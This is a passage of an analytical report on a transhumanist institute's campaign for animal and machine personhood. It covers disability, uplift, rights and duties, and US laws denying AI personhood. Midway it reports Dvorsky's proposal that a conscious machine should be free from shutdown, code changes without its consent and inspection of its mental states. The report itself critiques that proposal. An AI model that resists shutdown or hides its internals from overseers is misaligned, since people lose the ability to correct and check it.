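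A dispute over a severely disabled girl named Ashley shows that ideas about mental capacity can affect how people treat disabled humans. Her parents chose treatment to keep her small and prevent her sexual development. BioEdge reports that they borrowed Dvorsky's argument that she would keep more dignity in a healthier body "more suited to her state of development". The National Disability Rights Network's *Devaluing People with Disabilities* (2012) objected to the idea that such treatment does no harm because the patient is too disabled to know. It holds that every person is born with inherent dignity, which disability does not change. Dvorsky's argument, as BioEdge gives it, concerned Ashley's comfort and did not deny that she was a person. But it tied her dignity to her mental development, which Somerville thought dangerous.

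The program's best available reply comes from Steven Wise. In 2001 the law professor Laurence Tribe, who admired Wise's work, warned that the consequences could be "genocidal and horrific" once infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's had only the rights that others chose to grant them. Wise answered that autonomy is sufficient for rights but not necessary, so a being without it might have rights on other grounds. The IEET could give the same answer, because its mission statement refers to "sufficient" criteria.

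Cupp (2015), who reports this exchange in *Human Responsibility, Not Legal Personhood, For Nonhuman Animals*, asks what the other grounds are. Wise denies that being human is enough. Cupp asks why, if a permanently comatose infant has rights because of its dignity, every animal would not have the same dignity. He also predicts that linking personhood to intelligence would slowly weaken people's commitment to protecting impaired humans, even if unintentionally. Wise's distinction does not answer the serious question about grounds. Cupp's prediction is harder to assess because he expects the damage to take many years.

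Relationship-based accounts of moral status also face this difficulty. In *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, Häyry (2016) argues that neither Jeff McMahan's psychological account nor Eva Kittay's relationship-based one supports, by itself, the conclusions its author wants about infants with severe cognitive disabilities. Andrews and colleagues start by requiring that a concept of personhood include chimpanzees without excluding any human, and they reject any account that fails to do so. This requirement is sensible, and the IEET never adopted one like it.

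The theologian Charles Camosy shows that someone can share Smith's concern for the weak and still accept non-human persons. In Catholic Moral Theology's *The “Real and Present Threat” of Non-Human Personhood?*, he reminds Smith that Christian thinkers such as Thomas Aquinas gave humans a modest place in creation, below the angels. Angels are persons in this tradition, so a person need not be human. Camosy defines a person as a "substance of a rational and relational nature" and thinks that chimpanzees and dolphins may qualify. He argues that recognising them need not lower anyone else's moral status, because moral status is "not a zero sum game".

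Camosy's argument is a good answer to the fear that recognizing animals as persons must lower the status of humans. But it supports the IEET less than it seems to, because it relies on a being's nature, while the program's criteria concern what a mind can do. In the tradition Camosy draws on, a newborn has a rational nature before it can reason, and an adult who loses that ability through injury still has one. Hughes rejected the idea of a fixed human nature altogether.

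### Whether rights require duties

Another objection is that animals cannot have rights because they cannot have responsibilities. An elephant, for example, cannot obey a law or be held responsible for breaking one. A reader commenting on the IEET's 2011 announcement wrote that species with the rights of persons would have to meet "the basic responsibilities of being a person".

Smith's version depends on moral agency, the ability to act on judgements of right and wrong. In First Things, he argues that humans have duties towards animals because humans are moral agents, but that animals do not belong in the human moral community. On this view, cruelty to animals is wrong even though animals have no rights.

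At Yale, Wise replied that children "have lots of rights" without the responsibilities, and he said the same of severely disabled people. He was asking only for freedom from harm and confinement, which requires nothing of the animal. Davis objected at the same conference to comparing animals with children, but her objection doesn't refute Wise's point, which concerns legal duties rather than intelligence. The Nonhuman Rights Project adds that the law has recognised ships, religious idols and a river as legal persons.

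The reply refutes the claim that each individual must bear duties to have rights. Cupp instead claims that rights belong to a community whose members can normally bear duties. He includes children and impaired adults because they are human, and because everyone else in the community has been a child and could become impaired. He includes companies because they stand in for their human stakeholders. A New York appeals court used much the same reasoning when it rejected Tommy's case.

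Cupp's account explains why an infant has rights, but it does so by making rights depend on species again. If an unusual chimpanzee learned to keep promises and accept blame, it would still have no rights by Cupp's standard, because chimpanzees do not normally do these things, while a human who could never do either would have rights. Cupp can point to the bonds between humans to explain the difference. Those bonds are a good reason to care for an infant, but most people think an infant nobody loves has the same rights as any other.

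### Four beings and three tests

The following comparison, which is original to this report, applies three tests to an adult chimpanzee, a hen, a healthy newborn and an imaginary machine that is conscious, self-aware and able to converse. The capacity test is whether the individual now shows self-awareness, acts with aims in mind and communicates with symbols. The sentience test is whether it can have good or bad experiences, and the species test is whether it is human.

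| Being | Capacity test | Sentience test | Species test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Included, if its gestures count as symbols | Included | Excluded |
| Hen | Excluded on present evidence | Included | Excluded |
| Newborn child | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Conscious machine | Included | Included only if it can feel pleasure or pain | Excluded |

No single test counts both chimpanzees and newborns as persons while excluding hens, though the program needs roughly that result. The sentience test includes chimpanzees and newborns, but using it means accepting Francione's view that hens are persons too. Counting anything that passes either the capacity test or the species test would include chimpanzees and newborns and exclude hens, and it would also include machines with the required capacities. But newborns would then be persons only because they are human, a reason Dvorsky called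 empty.

A defender could instead loosen the capacity test to count what a being could become. Riddle quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that a person must be the kind of being that can make choices and plans, "however damaged these capacities may be in practice". This includes newborns and adults with severe brain injuries. BioEdge's *A more inclusive view of personhood* explains that some conservative bioethicists go further and attribute a "radical capacity" for conscious activity to every human being. On their view, fetuses are also persons, which Hughes denied.

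## The objections to including machines and enhanced animals

The capacity test that leaves out newborns would admit a conscious machine, and Dvorsky welcomed that result. In March 2012, about a year after the program began, the IEET published an essay version of his 2010 talk on the Turing test. In it, he proposed rights for any machine that proved to be conscious. Nobody could shut it down against its will, experiment on it or rewrite its source code without its agreement. It could read all its code, choose whether to copy itself, keep its mental states private and decide its own future. It would also have the freedoms of "any person or citizen".

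Dvorsky wanted to settle these rules before any such machine existed. Otherwise, he argued, people might harm the first machine minds and set a precedent that would become harder to overturn with time. The treatment of intelligent animals gave him little hope that people would treat machines better. Most of the immediate steps he proposed therefore concerned animals. He wanted advocates to win them legally binding rights, then use those rights as precedents once conscious machines appeared.

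Dvorsky's list goes well beyond what the program asked for animals, and parts of it are hard to reconcile. Citizens can vote, and a voter that can copy itself could swing an election. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that one company could mass-produce digital voters in this way. The right to privacy is also awkward given his view that only a system's internal processes can show whether it is conscious. If a machine could hide those processes, nobody could check it again after its code had changed.

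The argument from precedent depends on why courts rule for the animals. If a court freed a chimpanzee because it is self-aware, lawyers could cite the ruling on behalf of a self-aware machine, but the ruling would give software little support if it relied on the chimpanzee's nervous system or its kinship with humans.

### Hughes and Brin on uplift

Hughes hoped that altered animals would settle the argument over whether personhood depends on species. In *Citizen Cyborg*, he predicted that chimpanzees with human intellectual abilities would force people to admit that personhood is "the ticket to citizenship", whether or not the citizen is human. Smith quotes the passage in *Transhumanists Launch Campaign for Animal Personhood*, published in First Things.

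David Brin coined the word "uplifting" for the enhancement of animals. According to the IEET, he said at Yale that humans owe it to animals to help them through an "evolutionary glass ceiling", and that nobody should assume animals live ideal lives in nature. He had told Dvorsky in an earlier interview that whales, primates, crows, parrots and seals seem stuck at roughly the same level of thought and language. First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (2012) quotes him imagining "dolphin philosophers, bonobo therapists, raven playwrights and poets". *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* quotes Dvorsky's view that humanity is "obligated to uplift non-human animals" if it can do so safely.

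The hopes for uplift are hard to reconcile with the program's claim that apes and dolphins already have the traits of persons. If that claim is right, they don't need uplift to qualify. An engineered chimpanzee that could argue its own case would also prove nothing about ordinary chimpanzees.

Smith thought Hughes had undermined his own argument, because engineering animals to be like humans concedes that humans are exceptional. Smith was partly right, since Hughes did take human abilities as the standard, which Davis also objects to in the ranking of animals. But if a chimpanzee with those abilities would be a person, then personhood depends on abilities rather than species, which was Hughes's point. Readers can test whether they would consider such a chimpanzee a person by imagining one, so nobody has to create it.

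### Whether the program had a hidden purpose

Smith wrote little about apes or elephants in his post about the program. He argued that transhumanists want to redesign human beings and that human exceptionalism is the main obstacle. He thought the easiest way to weaken it might be "indirectly and by stealth", by persuading society to raise other species to human status. He saw the program as an attempt to do this.

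Writing from a different political direction, the Berkeley scholar Dale Carrico had accused transhumanists of concealment. In *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity*, Carrico (2008) wrote that marginal futurist groups sometimes seek respectability by hiding their most distinctive beliefs. But he published this almost three years before the program began and was criticising the politics of transhumanist organisations in general, so it is not evidence about a campaign for animals.

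Smith was right that the causes are connected but wrong that the connection was hidden. Hughes and Dvorsky openly wanted the same principle to serve both. Hughes had published his hopes for uplifted chimpanzees in a book, and Dvorsky wrote in a 2012 essay on the institute's website that extending personhood beyond humans is an issue for "animal rights activists as well as transhumanists".

Even a hidden motive would not refute the argument, because if a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, that right does not depend on what Dvorsky hoped to gain by defending it. Smith's theory also fits the program's demands poorly. He feared that redesigners would have "a much freer hand" once humans lost their special status, yet the program wanted to protect more beings from experiments and did not propose removing any protection from humans. His remaining worry, that the capacity test itself endangers weaker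 humans, can be judged without any theory about motives.

Motives matter to potential allies. An animal advocate could reasonably ask which side the institute would take if the interests of animals conflicted with the ambitions of transhumanists, as they may over uplift.

### Whether a machine could have a mind

In his reply to Dvorsky's essay, Smith denied that the question of machine rights could ever arise. He argued that machine minds would only be "super sophisticated computer programs", so people could never have duties towards them. He had given fuller reasons in December 2009, when he answered an article by Peter Singer and Agata Sagan about robots with feelings. He wrote that people could damage a robot but could no more harm it than they could harm a toaster. In his view, humans are alive, have free will and are moral by nature, whereas a robot would only follow its programming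 and mimic human abilities.

Dvorsky accepted the distinction between damage and harm, which is why he saw nothing wrong with kicking BigDog. But Smith did not explain why only a living thing can be harmed, and said only that being alive "should matter". Free will and a moral nature cannot be the reason, since a hen makes no moral choices and can still suffer.

Smith's point about mimicry is stronger, and today's chatbots have made it more important. They are trained on human writing, so they can describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any. Dvorsky agreed that behaviour proves little. He distinguished artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness and held that only consciousness gives a machine moral worth. He and Smith disagreed instead about whether studying a machine's inner workings could ever show that it has a mind.

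Nobody can yet say who is right. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, write that we do not know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it. This uncertainty makes Smith's "never" far too confident. It is also a problem for Dvorsky's plan, which relied on neuroscientists to find the processes that produce awareness.

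Even if Smith were right, a machine could still become a legal person, since companies are legal persons without being conscious. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue, according to AI Frontiers, that advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account, since a system with its own goals would have something to lose. Dvorsky also wanted advanced machines to answer for their actions, but he started from what people owe to machines, whereas this proposal is mainly about protecting people.

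### Whether robots would overtake chickens

In her 2014 article for the institute's journal, Davis wrote that it was reasonable to worry that robots might become persons "long before, if ever, chickens" do, because so many powerful people are dazzled by computers. She repeated the warning in a podcast after New York's highest court ruled against Happy, an elephant. She used the case as an example of how the law still withholds personhood from undeniably sentient animals.

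Her objection is about priorities, and it does not show that a machine could never deserve rights. Dvorsky's plan put animals first and machines later, as she would have preferred, although his animals were apes and elephants. Her fear has not come true in law so far. The law professor Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found only one possible case of a government recognising a robot as a person. In 2017, at a technology investment conference, Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for Sophia, a humanoid robot. It never released documents to confirm the grant, which was probably a publicity stunt. Meanwhile, cruelty laws protect animals, and a few courts abroad have recognised some animals as rights holders.

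Commercial interests are a better reason to share her worry than people's fascination with computers. Liebman notes that personhood for AI could shield people from liability for what their machines do, much as corporate personhood does now. Some companies might therefore profit from it. No comparable industry would profit from personhood for hens, and farming businesses would lose a great deal.

Samir Chopra was more hopeful in the abstract of his Yale talk. He wrote that the objections he had met to artificial persons had taught him about people's relations with animals. He concluded that arguing for artificial persons is not anti-humanist and should help people judge animals' rights "more sympathetically". According to the IEET, he also said that calling animals "not-persons" has let people keep exploiting them, and that artificial agents face the same danger.

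Chopra's claim is plausible as a point about reasoning. Someone who accepts that a program could hold a legal right can't consistently deny rights to a hen just because she isn't human. Writers on machines do often have animals in mind. Harris found the word "animals" in 216 of 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities. But those writers disagree about whether comparing the two helps, and a word count can't show that any animal has benefited. Chopra's argument also doesn't address Davis's worry about where public sympathy and money would go.

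### Whether uplift violates the right to one's own body

Davis also objected that uplift, by engineering a cleverer brain, conflicts with the right to bodily integrity that the Nonhuman Rights Project wants courts to recognise, because an animal's brain is part of its body. She compared uplift with proposals to remove chickens' brains so that they would suffer less on farms. In both cases, she argued, humans reshape animals to suit themselves and then say the animals benefit.

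She did not name the program, but her objection applies especially to it. The IEET opposed experiments on non-human persons, among whom it counted great apes, but researchers could hardly learn to uplift chimpanzees without experimenting on them.

Hughes comes closest to a reply in the 2012 article by Dvorsky that Smith quoted. He acknowledged that the experiments could make animals suffer, but thought the animals involved might benefit directly. He said the ethics were "at least" slightly better if the research might one day allow apes to argue for themselves. He thought this argument applied better to drugs and genetic changes than to brain implants.

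His reply does not meet the objection. The apes that could eventually speak for themselves would probably not be the ones that suffered in the early trials, and few people would let researchers injure one child to make later children cleverer. Dvorsky's condition that uplift be safe would remove much of the harm, but the apes still would not have consented. Andrew Fenton, another speaker at Yale, drew on the ethics of research on children to argue that people should not destroy animals' ability to refuse experiments and that animals can express dissent, which would mean that a chimpanzee that resisted the procedure had refused it.

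Davis's objection has limits. A vet who operates on an injured elephant also alters its body without consent, but the operation meets a need that the elephant already has. Changing an embryo is a harder case for the objection, because the resulting animal never had a different body to violate. That would not excuse the failed attempts, or what researchers did to the females that carried the embryos.

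### Whether the concern came too early

AI systems have become far more capable since Dvorsky wrote his essay, but this is not evidence that they can feel. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) states that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

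The Regulatory Review reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 the company's researchers described structures inside the model that resemble emotions and influence its behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether it feels anything. Their work is close to the kind of internal study that Dvorsky called for, but it has not answered his question. Some critics suspect that companies stress the uncertainty to deflect oversight.

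Philosophers now argue about how to act under that uncertainty. In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, Sebo (2025) makes a case for treating insects and some future AI systems as legal persons because there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient or otherwise matter morally. He recommends looking in other beings for features that accompany sentience in humans, and treating these as evidence, but not proof. This method is less reliable for chatbots than for crabs because chatbots are trained to imitate people. Sebo's standard is also much lower than the program's. It would protect ants, though he expects few immediate practical consequences for machines.

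Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reach the opposite conclusion without relying on Smith's "never". They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. They argue that even if an AI system of today's kind were conscious, it would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems resemble swarms more than individuals. This is a serious difficulty for Dvorsky's list, because a right not to be shut down presupposes one individual who would be shut down, and it is unclear who that is when thousands of copies of a program run at once.

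Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how much is at stake in the program's last step, which is to grant rights to machines on the basis of their capacities. If anything able to deliberate consciously at a human level deserves at least equal rights with humans, and AI systems will soon have that ability, then human interests might have to give way, especially if the machines were numerous and wanted different things. They consider neither premise unreasonable, and they decline to say whether people should accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

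Dvorsky therefore did not ask the question too early, but his detailed list of rights was premature because nobody can yet say which machines, if any, would qualify.

### Laws against animal and machine persons

Some American legislators have now settled the question of AI personhood in advance, as Dvorsky wanted, but by denying it. AI Frontiers counts bills against AI personhood in twelve states since 2022, four of which became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman's closer reading suggests that North Dakota's law does not belong on the list, because legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

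The early laws group animals with machines. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) adds weather, plants and any other organism "that is not a human being". Under that wording, Hughes's uplifted chimpanzee would not be a person, no matter how well it argued. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored a similar bill in Ohio, has said that "it makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak".

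Liebman's account of the debates shows how personhood for animals and personhood for AI became linked. The Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had brought the issue to her because it feared personhood for animals. She also warned her colleagues about a brothel staffed by robots. One senator said that personhood for AI, animals and objects struck him as "a little too 'woke'". The Utah sponsor cited Happy's case. AI Frontiers concludes that AI was "almost an afterthought" in the first wave of bills.

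There is no evidence that the IEET's program provoked these laws, but they expose a weakness in its strategy, because linking animals and machines means that a defeat for one can also hurt the other. Dvorsky assumed that animals would win first and that the precedent would then extend to machines. Instead, Happy lost, and her case helped prompt a law that excludes machines as well as animals. The laws also count against Chopra's hope, since at least some legislators who considered animals and artificial persons together became less sympathetic to both.

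More recent bills concentrate on AI. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* makes a similar declaration. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", a comparison similar to Smith's toaster. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94–2, and Tennessee's passed 93–2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

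Religious belief is only part of the explanation. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also lists child safety and the wish to keep humans accountable for harm. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, is proposing a bill to stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. This aim is sensible, and Dvorsky partly shared it, since he held owners and developers responsible for what simpler machines do. But a legislature can hold owners liable for the harm their machines cause without declaring that no machine will ever feel anything. The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review.

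The Nonhuman Rights Project sued in January 2025 to challenge Utah's law. Jake Davis explains in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the group argues the legislature took over the courts' role in deciding who has rights. The case was still pending in June 2026. The group works only for animals, but it wants the court to strike down the whole law, so a victory would also remove Utah's ban on recognising machines as persons.
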